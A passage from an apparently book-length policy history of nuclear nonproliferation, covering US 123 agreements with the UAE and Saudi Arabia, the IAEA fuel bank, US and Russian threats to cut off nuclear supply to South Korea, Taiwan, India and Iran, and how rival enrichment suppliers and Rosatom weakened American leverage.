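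The United States has managed to take back spent fuel only from research reactors. Many of those it helped build abroad ran on highly enriched uranium, some of it suitable for a bomb. It accepted their spent fuel until 1988, let the policy lapse, and started again in 1996 with a programme for up to about 20 tonnes from 41 countries. Poorer countries paid nothing. The offer was meant to persuade operators to switch to low-enriched fuel, and it relieved them of waste that many could not store for long. The programme covered only about as much fuel as one large power reactor discharges in a year, but South Carolina, where much of it was to go, had gone to court to keep out an early shipment.

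The obstacles are much greater for power-reactor fuel. President Jimmy Carter's administration offered in 1977 to store a limited amount of foreign spent fuel, but Congress never funded the storage. The 1978 Act also requires Congress to review any plan to import such fuel. The United States has nowhere to put even its own spent fuel. The government promised to start collecting it from American utilities in 1998, gave up its planned burial site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 2010, and has since paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages. A senator would find it hard to explain to voters why foreign waste should come first. Russia changed its law in 2001 to allow imports of spent fuel for storage and reprocessing, so it can offer to take buyers' spent fuel when American companies cannot.

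### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The strictest American terms are in the UAE's 2009 agreement. The UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", which rules out enrichment and reprocessing even with equipment from other suppliers. It also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports. If it breaks the promise on enrichment and reprocessing, the United States can end cooperation and require the return of what it supplied. The UAE could still build an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but the plant's existence would breach the agreement, so inspectors would not have to argue about what it was for.

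American officials called these terms the "gold standard" and hoped other buyers in the region would accept them. Most would not, and in December 2013 the Obama administration decided to treat each country separately. Vietnam's agreement the next year only says in its preamble that Vietnam intends to buy fuel on the world market.

Nephew, a former State Department official, argues against insisting on the gold standard, a buyer's promise not to enrich. He points out that a government can revoke the promise, and that demanding it puts American firms at a disadvantage against sellers who don't. He would rely on better inspection, and on sanctions against any country that starts enriching after it signs a 123 agreement. He also reports that supporters of binding promises reply that looser American terms in the past did not stop buyers from diverting American help to weapons.

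Saudi Arabia refused to give up enrichment, which delayed its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States for years. Its crown prince has also said the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did. The two governments signed the agreement in July 2026. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the deal upholds "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation".

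The agreement contains the nine legal requirements and does not itself approve enrichment. The two sides will spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes commercial sense, and any transfer of technology would need further agreements. Enrichment would have to stay below 5 per cent, but the limit could rise to 19.9 per cent after a second study. That would be a big concession, because a plant that starts with the 1,000 atoms of natural uranium in the earlier count and enriches them to 20 per cent has to remove only about 27 more atoms to reach 90 per cent.

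Americans could build and run an enrichment plant on Saudi soil as a "black box" whose technology the Saudis would never see. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, doubts that the United States could keep the knowledge from leaking or protect the plant in a war. She notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a 123 agreement.

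Saudi Arabia also avoided the Additional Protocol. Instead, it accepted a separate safeguards agreement with the United States that IAEA inspectors would carry out. That agreement appears to cover only sites where the two countries work together, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

Experts at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy disagree about how much this matters. One finds the text reassuring because the Saudis have apparently promised to cooperate only with the United States, which gives Washington an effective veto over enrichment and reprocessing, and because the new safeguards include the core of the Additional Protocol. A colleague replies that the inspection plan relies on the same promise. If Saudi Arabia took equipment from another country or secretly built a plant, the new safeguards would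 not cover the site, a loophole the colleague says "could prove a fatal flaw".

The second expert has the better argument on inspections, because governments created the Additional Protocol to find secret plants, and inspectors confined to declared sites will probably miss them. The veto may also be temporary. Davenport cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia may enrich on its own or with another partner after ten years if the study recommends against enrichment. Two side letters to the agreement remain secret, so outsiders cannot check this.

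The day after Wright signed, President Donald Trump added the condition that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text he sent to Congress in August does not mention this condition. On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the deal, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), which meant the 30-year agreement could take effect that month. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says the new Congress could still make the agreement difficult to carry out.

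The concession may extend beyond Saudi Arabia. In 2009 the United States promised the UAE terms no less favourable than any it later gave another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons, so the UAE can now ask to reopen its agreement.

### Fuel banks

A government that gives up enrichment needs to trust that it can always buy fuel. The 1978 Act's statement of purpose in the U.S. Code (2014) therefore includes making the United States a reliable supplier. The Act also proposed an international fuel authority with its own stock of uranium. Only countries that set up no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under their own control would have qualified for its help. The authority was never created. President George W. Bush similarly proposed in 2004 that suppliers guarantee fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing.

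Many developing countries objected that accepting such offers meant trading away a treaty right. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It does not mention enrichment, and American governments have generally denied that it creates a specific right to enrich, but many other governments read it that way. The objecting countries also saw the bargain as unfair, because countries that already had enrichment plants would keep them, while everyone else would permanently give up the option in return for a promise from suppliers whose reliability was in doubt.

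These objections held up a proposed IAEA fuel bank when the agency's board discussed it in June 2009. The board approved the plan in December 2010, after supporters made clear that countries using the bank would keep all their rights. The bank opened in 2017 at a metals plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, and received its uranium in 2019. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the American investor Warren Buffett and $10 million from the UAE.

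The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which the plant stores as a solid in steel cylinders. About 61 tonnes of that is uranium, enough to fuel one large reactor for roughly two and a half years. That would greatly help a country with a single power station but would barely help Japan or South Korea. A buyer would still have to pay the market price and find a company to turn the uranium into fuel assemblies, the step at which a supplier has the most leverage.

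A country can draw on the bank only if it has lost its supply for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical and cannot buy elsewhere. It must also have whole-country safeguards in force and no open dispute with the IAEA's board over them. A government whose supplier cut it off over an unrelated political quarrel could therefore get fuel, unless the board was investigating it for possible weapons work.

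## Threats to withhold nuclear supply and what they achieved

Between 1975 and 2007 the United States threatened to withhold nuclear supply from South Korea, Taiwan and India, and Russia apparently did the same to Iran. South Korea gave way once and Taiwan did so repeatedly, while India and Iran held out. But South Korea and Taiwan also relied on the United States for their defence, so their concessions do not by themselves show that the nuclear threats worked.

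### South Korea and the French plant

President Park Chung-hee wanted a nuclear weapon because he doubted that American protection would last. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea, and the next year Park's government began a secret weapons programme. It had no plutonium. To get some, it arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from a French company and looked to Canada for a reactor. French officials were open about the talks. In the National Security Archive's *U.S. Embassy Paris telegram 28641*, American diplomats reported hearing from them that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both Pakistan and South Korea. (The Archive, at George Washington University, collects and publishes declassified documents.)

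South Korea was industrialising fast, and imports had risen from under 10 per cent of its energy supply to more than half by the early 1970s. Then the price of oil jumped, and Park's answer was nuclear power. An American company was building the first plant, Kori-1, and a second, Kori-2, depended on $249 million in credits from the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. The credits equalled about 1 per cent of South Korea's national output in 1975. Both plants would need enriched fuel, and the United States dominated that market outside the communist countries. This gave the United States leverage over Park's plans, but a fuel cut-off in 1975 would not have reduced South Korea's electricity supply, because Kori-1 did not open until 1978.

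The first American warning to South Korea about reprocessing was mild. In 1975 Jan Lodal and David Elliott, of the National Security Council staff, sent Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a draft instruction for the embassy in Seoul to tell the South Koreans that reprocessing could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, particularly the Kori-2 loan, and to ask them not to go ahead. In a second version of the memorandum, Lodal and Elliott explained that the matter was urgent because North Korea would press its allies for a similar reprocessing plant, and China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their territory.

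South Korea decided to proceed anyway. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, American officials then proposed telling South Korea more bluntly that, if the plant went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for the $249 million and refuse to let South Korea reprocess any fuel of American origin. Canada, the other likely source of reactors, threatened to withhold them unless South Korea gave up the plant, according to Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Together these steps would have left the French plant with almost nothing it could legally process.

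Congress made the threat more believable, because Park could not assume that a friendly president would get him the loan anyway. According to another memorandum in the Archive's collection, the chairman of a House banking subcommittee had told the Export-Import Bank that it would probably be "most inadvisable" to finance Kori-2 unless South Korea dropped the plant.

The Americans also brought the alliance into the dispute. Ambassador Richard Sneider asked a senior official whether South Korea was prepared to risk its "vital partnership" with the United States, in security as well as in nuclear power. After talking to Sneider, the British ambassador noted that the Americans had threatened to end all economic aid and withdraw their nuclear weapons from South Korea. Some later accounts, based on interviews, say that Washington threatened to end the alliance, but no declassified document shows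 such a threat. Meanwhile, President Gerald Ford was reassuring Park that American troops would stay.

France would lose a contract if South Korea cancelled, but American officials wrote that the French would not object. They wrote this in a message asking another government, apparently Canada's, to join the pressure. Kissinger tried to keep the French cooperative by explaining in *State Department telegram 299089* that the United States was not trying to exclude France from selling reactors or fuel fabrication to South Korea.

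South Korea cancelled the reprocessing plant in January 1976. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, calls the American effort successful. It did stop the plant, but Park remained interested in a bomb. Jimmy Carter won the presidency that November after promising to withdraw American forces from South Korea, and in December Park's government set up a new institute for research on reprocessing and fuel. In 1978 the CIA reported that officials in the country's nuclear research community wanted to keep the weapons option open. South Korean scientists secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s.

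### Taiwan gives way repeatedly

Taiwan's government began working towards a bomb after China tested one in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test, and built a small reprocessing laboratory. It also planned a large nuclear power industry. The island imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, mostly oil, and its power reactors were American designs that would run on American-supplied fuel.

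In 1976, after reports that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing spent fuel, American diplomats got Premier Chiang Ching-kuo to promise that it would not. They were not satisfied with how he kept the promise, so the next year they made further nuclear cooperation conditional on Taiwan dismantling its reprocessing laboratory and shutting down its research reactor until the two governments agreed on how it would operate. Taiwan complied. In 1978 the United States objected again, to suspected enrichment research, and Chiang gave new assurances.

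Miller cites direct evidence that fuel mattered to these decisions. In an account of a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept the American terms because nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The account is second-hand, from a master's thesis, but it describes what officials told each other in private, where they had less reason to flatter the Americans or hide a fear of losing military protection. As in South Korea, the officials were worried about losing fuel in the future, since Taiwan's first power reactor did not start supplying electricity until late that year.

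Taiwan tried again a decade later, in 1987, when its nuclear research institute began building hot cells, shielded rooms in which technicians can separate plutonium by remote control. Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of the institute, had been informing the CIA, and in January 1988 he left for the United States. American officials demanded that Taiwan stop work on the hot cells and close the research reactor for good, and Taiwan did both within months.

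By then the fuel trade was far more important to Taiwan. Six American-designed reactors had been producing around half of its electricity, and it would have had trouble finding another supplier because most governments no longer recognised it. The United States had also withdrawn recognition in 1979 and ended its defence treaty a year later, but it still sold Taiwan weapons that few other countries would supply. Taiwan's government therefore had good reason to protect both its fuel supply and its arms supply, and its quick compliance doesn't show which mattered more.

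### India and the Tarapur reactors

India had shown in 1974 that it could build nuclear weapons, and it wanted to keep that ability and keep inspectors out of the plants that provided it. But it depended on the United States to fuel one power station, at Tarapur, north of Bombay, where General Electric had built two reactors that opened in 1969. A 1963 agreement required the United States to supply all the enriched uranium for these reactors for 30 years, and required India to use no other.

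American deliveries continued after the test, though with delays and growing opposition in Washington. The 1978 Act then required India to accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants within about two years or lose the fuel. Prime Minister Morarji Desai opposed nuclear explosions but refused inspections that the countries with nuclear weapons did not have to accept.

The American government could not agree whether to carry out the threat. In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission split evenly over a shipment, and Carter approved it himself. In May 1980, after the grace period had ended, the commission unanimously refused two more, totalling about 38 tonnes. Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop the sale, but the Senate allowed it by 48 to 46. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and Carter did not want to quarrel with India,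 the largest country in the region. Miller concludes that competing geopolitical priorities led the United States to waive its sanctions on both India and Pakistan.

Indian officials also made a threat. They said that if the United States broke its promise to supply fuel, India would no longer be bound by the agreement and could reprocess the spent fuel stored at Tarapur. Carter argued that continued deliveries would help preserve the safeguards there. A cut-off was intended to open more Indian plants to inspection, but it could have ended inspections at Tarapur.

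In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead of the United States. The Tarapur safeguards stayed in place, and India did not open its other plants to inspection. The agreement got the United States out of a dispute it was losing, in which India had lost only some time and electricity.

India held out mainly because it had little to lose. Tarapur's 420 megawatts were less than 2 per cent of the country's generating capacity by 1980. Losing the plant would have hurt Bombay and its surroundings, but India's other power reactors ran on natural uranium, which it could mine itself. In return for Tarapur's fuel, India would have had to give up much of its freedom to match China, which had defeated it in a war in 1962 and had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Once France was willing to sell the fuel, India no longer risked losing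 even Tarapur. The United States was not protecting India either, so it could not threaten to end an alliance and had no security guarantee to offer in place of a bomb.

### Bushehr's first fuel

Iran wanted to keep enriching uranium at Natanz. In December 2006 the United Nations Security Council ordered it to stop and imposed sanctions, but exempted the power reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr. Iran depended on Russia to finish the reactor and to supply its first fuel, due in March 2007.

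Russia did not deliver the fuel. Its state contractor said that Iran had fallen behind on its payments of about $25 million a month, which Iran denied, and Russian workers began to leave the site. The *New York Times* reported that month that Igor Ivanov, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, had privately told an Iranian official that Russia would withhold the fuel until Iran suspended enrichment. The Russian government denied linking the fuel to enrichment. Both explanations may be partly true, because a dispute over money let Russia press Iran without admitting that it was using the fuel as leverage.

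During the delay, Iran expanded its enrichment plant from about 330 running centrifuges in late 2006 to almost 3,000 by November 2007. Russia began delivering the fuel that December, although Iran had not suspended enrichment. Two weeks earlier, American intelligence agencies had published their judgement that Iran had halted its weapons design work in 2003.

Russia had a complete monopoly on fuel for Bushehr, but delaying the supply achieved nothing visible. Bushehr had never produced electricity, so the delay only postponed the start of a plant that was already years behind schedule. It also helped the Iranian officials who argued that the country should make its own fuel because foreigners could not be trusted to sell it. The enrichment plant at Natanz could not have replaced the Russian fuel any time soon, since Iran had neither the enrichment capacity nor the design for Bushehr's assemblies,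 but the argument for domestic fuel was still politically effective in Iran.

### How much did the nuclear trade add?

The amount of electricity at stake did not decide which buyers gave way in these disputes and which resisted.

| Episode | Electricity at stake when the threat came | Military support from the supplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | None yet | Defence treaty, troops and nuclear weapons | Cancelled the plant |
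| Taiwan, 1977 | None yet; officials expected about half | Defence treaty | Closed the laboratory |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Around half | Arms sales | Closed the research reactor |
| India, 1978–82 | Under 2 per cent of capacity | None to speak of | Refused |
| Iran, 2007 | None yet | Some arms sales, no protection | Refused |

Military dependence fits the outcomes better. The table has only five rows, two of them for the same government, and the buyers differed in many other ways. But it suggests that much of the leverage came from American protection.

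*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) argues that an ally in a dangerous place may want its own bomb as insurance, because it can never be sure that American protection will last. This differs from the usual view that a protected ally has no need of a bomb. Of 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War, 12 explored or pursued nuclear weapons. To stop an ally from getting a bomb, the protector has to threaten to abandon it militarily and also promise to keep protecting it if it complies. The threat works if the ally cannot defend itself alone.

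Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The country had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops and physical access to American nuclear weapons, but its leaders were still interested in having their own. They gave up the idea after both threats and assurances from the United States. In *Article Review 50* (2016), Miller finds this history convincing but asks how much assurance is enough. West German interest revived when President Lyndon Johnson dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which suggests that troops and consultation alone were not enough.

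West Germany shows that military pressure can work without a threat to cut off fuel, but the nuclear trade may still have mattered in Asia. In Seoul, American officials first threatened the Kori-2 loan and turned to the alliance only after South Korea refused, so the nuclear threat was not enough on its own at first. But it was specific, and they could carry it out without leaving South Korea open to attack. A threat to end the alliance would have been much harder to believe, because the United States had its own reasons to keep North Korea out. Taiwan's officials named fuel when they explained why they had to comply. Miller, who stresses the nuclear trade more than most scholars, says that both governments gave up their weapons programmes "partly" because of it and that threats to security and aid played a key role.

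Sweden is a better test of the effect of trade alone, because it was neutral and had no American security guarantee. In the late 1940s its government planned a nuclear power industry that would also supply plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s Sweden's reactors used American heavy water, and turning them to military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. Officials in the nuclear programme then found that light-water reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States had kept the price low partly to encourage that choice. The new reactors brought American inspections and produced plutonium less suited to bombs. Miller counts this dependence as a significant reason for Sweden's decision not to build a weapon, though not the only one. The dependence influenced Sweden slowly, through its choice of reactor, without an open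 American threat.

Japan depended on the United States for both nuclear supply and security, yet the United States did not use its full leverage. It supplied about 90 per cent of Japan's imported uranium and enrichment services and had a legal right to block reprocessing at a new plant at Tokai. When Carter objected to the plant in 1977, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called it "a life or death issue". The two governments agreed to a two-year trial, in which Japan could operate the plant but had to postpone other plutonium work. American officials feared lasting resentment in Japan at a time when the Soviet Union was building up its forces in the region. An alliance gives a supplier more leverage but can also make it reluctant to use that leverage.

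### Buyers who never had to be threatened

The governments most easily deterred by sanctions may never start a weapons programme, and so never face sanctions. Miller (2014) builds a theory on this point in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*. From 1976 Congress passed laws that cut off American economic and military aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards, so leaders could see the penalty in advance. Miller argues that leaders who depended on the United States then stayed away from nuclear weapons, while those who didn't went ahead and were sanctioned with little effect.

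The record of sanctions could understate how often the policy worked. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Fourteen depend on the United States and drop the idea when they read the law. The other six start programmes, the United States imposes sanctions on all six, and one stops. The historical record would show one success in six, although the policy stopped 15 governments out of 20. This assumes that all 14 would otherwise have gone ahead. If ten of them would have lost interest anyway, the policy stopped only five.

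Miller tests the theory using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. If the threat of sanctions deters, countries that depend on the United States should show more restraint than others mainly after the late 1970s, when the threat became credible. Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) reports that pattern. It also finds that sanctions mostly failed once the United States had imposed them, and that deterrence accounts for much of the decline in new weapons programmes. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the following three decades, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

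South Korea and Taiwan look like exceptions, since both depended on the United States and started programmes anyway. Miller argues that they began before the United States had a reputation for punishing such attempts, and therefore underestimated the risk. They stopped when they learned how serious it was. This explanation fits the dates of their first programmes, but not Taiwan's attempt in 1987, when its leaders had already been caught and threatened. Taiwan's leaders may have hoped to keep that attempt secret.

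The decline has other possible causes. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same years, and the main suppliers agreed to restrict sales of reprocessing and enrichment plants. Miller's comparison of dependent with independent countries helps control for these changes, which should have affected both groups. But the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much their governments cared about foreign trade.

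The study also defines vulnerability broadly, as a country's overall economic and military dependence on the United States, so its results cannot show how many governments held back for fear of losing reactor fuel. Miller's 2017 article offers more direct evidence. Among countries pursuing nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, those with a power reactor running or under construction faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years, against 8.9 per cent for the others. A reactor seems to attract attention and give the United States something to withhold. But these figures do not measure whether the sanctions worked, and Miller himself says that American sanctions alone have not been very effective at ending weapons programmes. At best they may have delayed some.

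Counting only successes would also leave out the harm pressure can do. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, argues that research on coercion should include its inadvertent risks. One such risk appeared at Tarapur, where the dispute gave India a legal argument for reprocessing fuel it had previously agreed to keep under American control.

### What the successful threats had in common

South Korea and Taiwan wanted a bomb for security, but the United States, which was threatening to cut off their nuclear supply, already provided much of their security. They could give up the bomb and remain protected. India and Iran would have given up a military option in exchange for electricity, which is a poor trade for a government that feels threatened or wants the status of a nuclear power.

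The Americans also made limited demands, and made them early. South Korea had to cancel a plant it had not yet built, and Taiwan had to close a laboratory, some unfinished hot cells and a research reactor. Neither had to shut down its power stations or admit it had wanted a weapon. India would have had to open facilities it had spent decades developing, and Iran would have had to stop a national project its leaders had publicly defended. Making demands early required good information, which in Taiwan came from inspectors and a spy.

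No other supplier offered South Korea an alternative. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits the halt to collaboration among the three governments as well as to American pressure. France had a signed contract in South Korea but agreed not to defend it. In India, France took over the fuel supply with American approval.

Finally, buyers that complied kept the financing or fuel they had feared losing. South Korea got its American-financed reactor at Kori, which opened in 1983, and Taiwan got fuel for all six of its plants. Miller (2019) argues that the United States must make such rewards prompt and real for sanctions to remain useful, and that it may have to put non-proliferation ahead of its other disputes with a country. Both have become harder to promise. A review in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists,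 notes that Trump's rejection of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran showed how tempting it is for a president to abandon commitments made by a predecessor from the other party.

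## How buyers and rival suppliers weakened nuclear dependence

American officials could threaten South Korea and Taiwan with the loss of nuclear fuel because hardly anyone else sold enrichment to non-communist countries. By the end of the 1970s, European plants and the Soviet Union had won some of the customers, and the United States had given buyers several reasons to leave.

### The order books close

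The United States enriched uranium in three plants built for its weapons programme. Until 1973 it offered to supply whatever a utility's reactor needed for up to 30 years, and the utility could ask for more at 180 days' notice. That year the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, introduced a stricter contract. A customer now had to sign eight years before the first delivery, order fixed amounts for ten years, pay for them whether it needed them or not, and make an advance payment. According to *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the government wanted private companies to build the next enrichment plant, and those companies would need firm orders.

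Utilities signed anyway. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and many countries ordered reactors to replace oil. The commission was also accepting orders only for reactors that needed their first fuel before July 1982, which encouraged utilities to hurry. By July 1974 it had sold everything its plants could produce, and in August it stopped taking orders and did not resume for almost four years.

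Neff and Jacoby recount that the stop left reactors with a combined capacity of 44,000 megawatts, most of them abroad, without firm contracts. The commission offered these customers conditional contracts that would take effect only if American utilities began to reuse plutonium as fuel and so needed less enrichment. President Richard Nixon soon promised to supply them anyway, but they had already learned that the government might change its mind.

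The commission had run out of capacity and was not trying to threaten anyone. Neff and Jacoby think its motives were mainly domestic, but some foreign reactor makers suspected a scheme to sell more American reactors. Delays in export licences made matters worse. In 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to examine sensitive exports more closely, and West Germany's research minister said this "export ban" showed the need to become "as independent as possible from foreign energy sources".

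### Why buyers left

Western European countries had started looking for other suppliers several years earlier. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to build centrifuge plants together through a company called Urenco. European utilities began signing enrichment contracts with the Soviet Union the same year. West Germany bought the most, although Soviet troops were stationed across its eastern border. In 1972 France launched Eurodif, whose partners came to include Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran.

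These governments disliked relying on a single seller, and those with their own reactor makers also had a commercial reason to object. A German firm that wanted to export a reactor had to send its customer to the American government for fuel, while American firms were bidding for the same order. In 1971 the United States offered to share enrichment technology in a multinational plant, but it also wanted protection for American component makers and continued access to every market. This seems only to have strengthened European suspicions that the United States was using security to justify a commercial plan.

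The 1974 stop therefore can't explain why Urenco and Eurodif exist. It probably helped them find customers, because utilities that needed fuel for new reactors could not order it from the United States while the Europeans were building. Governments proposed further plants in the mid-1970s, when enrichment looked scarce, but most of these proposals had little result. Eurodif's partners, for example, postponed a second large plant as demand weakened.

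GAO concluded that American leverage from enrichment had already shrunk a great deal by the time the 1978 Act added conditions to existing deals. Another GAO report, *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), found little evidence that the Act itself had lost American companies any sales. Their share of nuclear export orders had already fallen from 85 per cent through 1972 to 42 per cent in the next three years, according to industry figures that GAO published in 1977.

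Foreign customers still resented the Act, and some named it as a reason to buy enrichment elsewhere. Foreign customers also obtained a new clause in their American contracts that let them cancel at no charge if the United States added further export conditions by law. A future Congress would therefore risk losing them if it tightened the terms again.

Canada, a large uranium exporter, had already found it hard to change the terms of existing deals. After India's 1974 test, it asked Japan and Western Europe to accept new conditions, including a Canadian veto on reprocessing. When talks failed, it stopped deliveries in 1977. Canadian officials said no reactor lost power, but the embargo held up contracts worth more than $300 million, and Canada's uranium industry pressed for a settlement. By early 1978 Canada had resumed sales. Japan accepted the veto, while the Europeans agreed only to consult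 Canada before reprocessing, under a three-year interim deal.

Cost became a bigger problem for the United States in the 1980s. Its plants pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and electricity made up about 85 per cent of the cost. Centrifuges needed about 5 per cent as much power. American law also required the government to charge customers the full cost, while foreign sellers could adjust their prices. *Uranium Enrichment* (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put the American price at $140 per unit of enrichment work and foreign prices at $100 to $120. By 1989 American officials believed the Soviet Union was offering $60 to $65, against an American price of $117.

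Yet Europe's governments had been willing to pay much more for enrichment from their own plants. GAO reported in 1989 that Urenco charged its own partners $178 a unit and Eurodif $193, although both would undercut the Americans elsewhere to sell their surplus. A large reactor needs about 100,000 units a year, so at these prices a Eurodif partner paid about $7.6 million a year extra for each reactor. Spread over the reactor's electricity, that is a little more than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, a small amount compared with the cost of an idle power station.

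Estimates of the American share of the market depend on which customers they include. Neff and Jacoby put it at roughly 90 per cent of demand outside the centrally planned economies in 1979. GAO left out American utilities and found that the United States had contracts for 71 per cent of the rest that year, with the share expected to fall to 43 per cent by 1990. For the world market as a whole, Mahrenholz and Quasebarth give 60 per cent for 1983, *The Economics of Strategic Choice* (Bodde, Quasebarth and Thomasian, 1986) gives 47 per cent for 1986, and Nuclear Engineering International gives about 37 per cent for 1998.

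By the formula used earlier, with the same illustrative value for ease of substitution, losing a supplier raises a buyer's enrichment costs by 86 per cent if that supplier has 71 per cent of the market, but by 32 per cent if it has 43 per cent. The United States could therefore expect to remain the largest seller in 1990 and still lose more than 60 per cent of its power to hurt its customers. This estimate understates the loss, because the formula ignores the spare capacity that rivals were eager to sell.

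The order of events suggests that buyers' wish for a second supplier started the shift away from American fuel, and that the 1974 halt in new American enrichment contracts sped it up. Low prices and surplus capacity then kept it going through the 1980s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 probably had the least effect on sales, though it confirmed buyers' belief that American terms could change at any time.

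The United States had lost some ability to punish buyers, but GAO saw some benefit in the outcome. Multinational plants in stable countries gave buyers a more secure supply, so a government that wanted its own enrichment plant would find it harder to claim that it needed one for fuel.

### Selling the fuel cycle itself

Competition between suppliers also changed what they were willing to sell. The United States would not export enrichment or reprocessing plants. France and West Germany, which were trying to break into a market that American companies dominated, could offer buyers those plants.

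Brazil had bought its first power reactor from the American manufacturer Westinghouse, and the 1974 stop left it without a firm promise of fuel for the next two. In June 1975 it signed a contract with West Germany for up to eight reactors, an enrichment plant, a fuel fabrication plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. In return, Germany gained privileges in mining Brazilian uranium. Brazil accepted safeguards stricter than the IAEA's, but it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not give up the right to nuclear explosives. GAO found that American non-proliferation policy contributed to the loss of this order and of others in Iran.

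South Africa's order the next year shows that a buyer may pay more for a supplier it trusts to deliver. General Electric made the lowest bid and expected to win, but South Africa chose a French group. Neff and Jacoby suggest that one reason may have been that General Electric could not easily guarantee fuel and parts under American licensing rules. They also mention rumours, which the French government denied, that France had promised to be lenient about safeguards.

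The suppliers soon saw the danger in competing this way. They began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed on common export guidelines, including restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. France said in 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in 1977. The Brazilian contract survived but delivered much less than it promised. Only one of the eight reactors has produced electricity, starting in 2000, and the German enrichment method used too much power to be commercially viable.

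Argentina developed enrichment without a foreign seller. In November 1983, the military government announced that its scientists could enrich uranium. They had been secretly building a plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, since 1978. Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who ran the nuclear programme, blamed the United States, which had stopped supplying enriched uranium for research reactors because Argentina refused whole-country safeguards.

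The cut-off strengthened Castro Madero's case, but it can't be the whole explanation. Argentina's power reactors ran on natural uranium, so the country lost only small amounts of research fuel, too little to justify building a plant on financial grounds alone. The generals also wanted to keep up with Brazil and valued technological independence for its own sake. Still, the United States had used up its leverage, since it had little else in the nuclear trade to withhold from Argentina.

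### Russia becomes the leading seller

The Soviet Union also gained from Europe's wish for a second supplier. Neff and Jacoby expected it to roughly match U.S. enrichment sales to Western Europe within a few years. It also built reactors in Eastern Europe and Finland, and in the 1980s overtook the United States in reactor exports.

American governments found it hard to support an industry that many voters had turned against. Opponents of nuclear power won important victories in the courts and in Congress during the 1970s, and domestic orders for new plants dried up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. President Ronald Reagan wanted looser export rules, but Congress resisted. The Soviet public had no comparable influence until the late 1980s, when political reforms let people protest after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet industry then stopped expanding too. The Russian state took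 firm control again under Vladimir Putin. In 2006 it set aside $54 billion for the nuclear industry, including $17 billion for reactors abroad, and the next year it consolidated the industry into a state corporation, Rosatom.

This history suggests that authoritarian governments have an advantage in a business where one sale ties up money for decades, perhaps more because of state ownership and cheap loans than because of the absence of elections. South Korea, a democracy with a state-controlled nuclear company, won the order for the UAE's four reactors in 2009. American companies, with less government money behind them, supplied four of the 33 reactors that foreign builders started between 2000 and the early 2020s, while Russia and China supplied 19.

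Rosatom offers buyers reactors, fuel, training and often financing. It is building two reactors in Bangladesh for about $12.6 billion, of which the Russian government is reportedly lending 90 per cent, and Russia is lending Egypt $25 billion for four more, according to Helmeci and Goldman (2025), in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance*. In Turkey, Rosatom owns the plant it is building and will sell the electricity. Its willingness to take back spent fuel particularly attracts buyers, according to Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance*.

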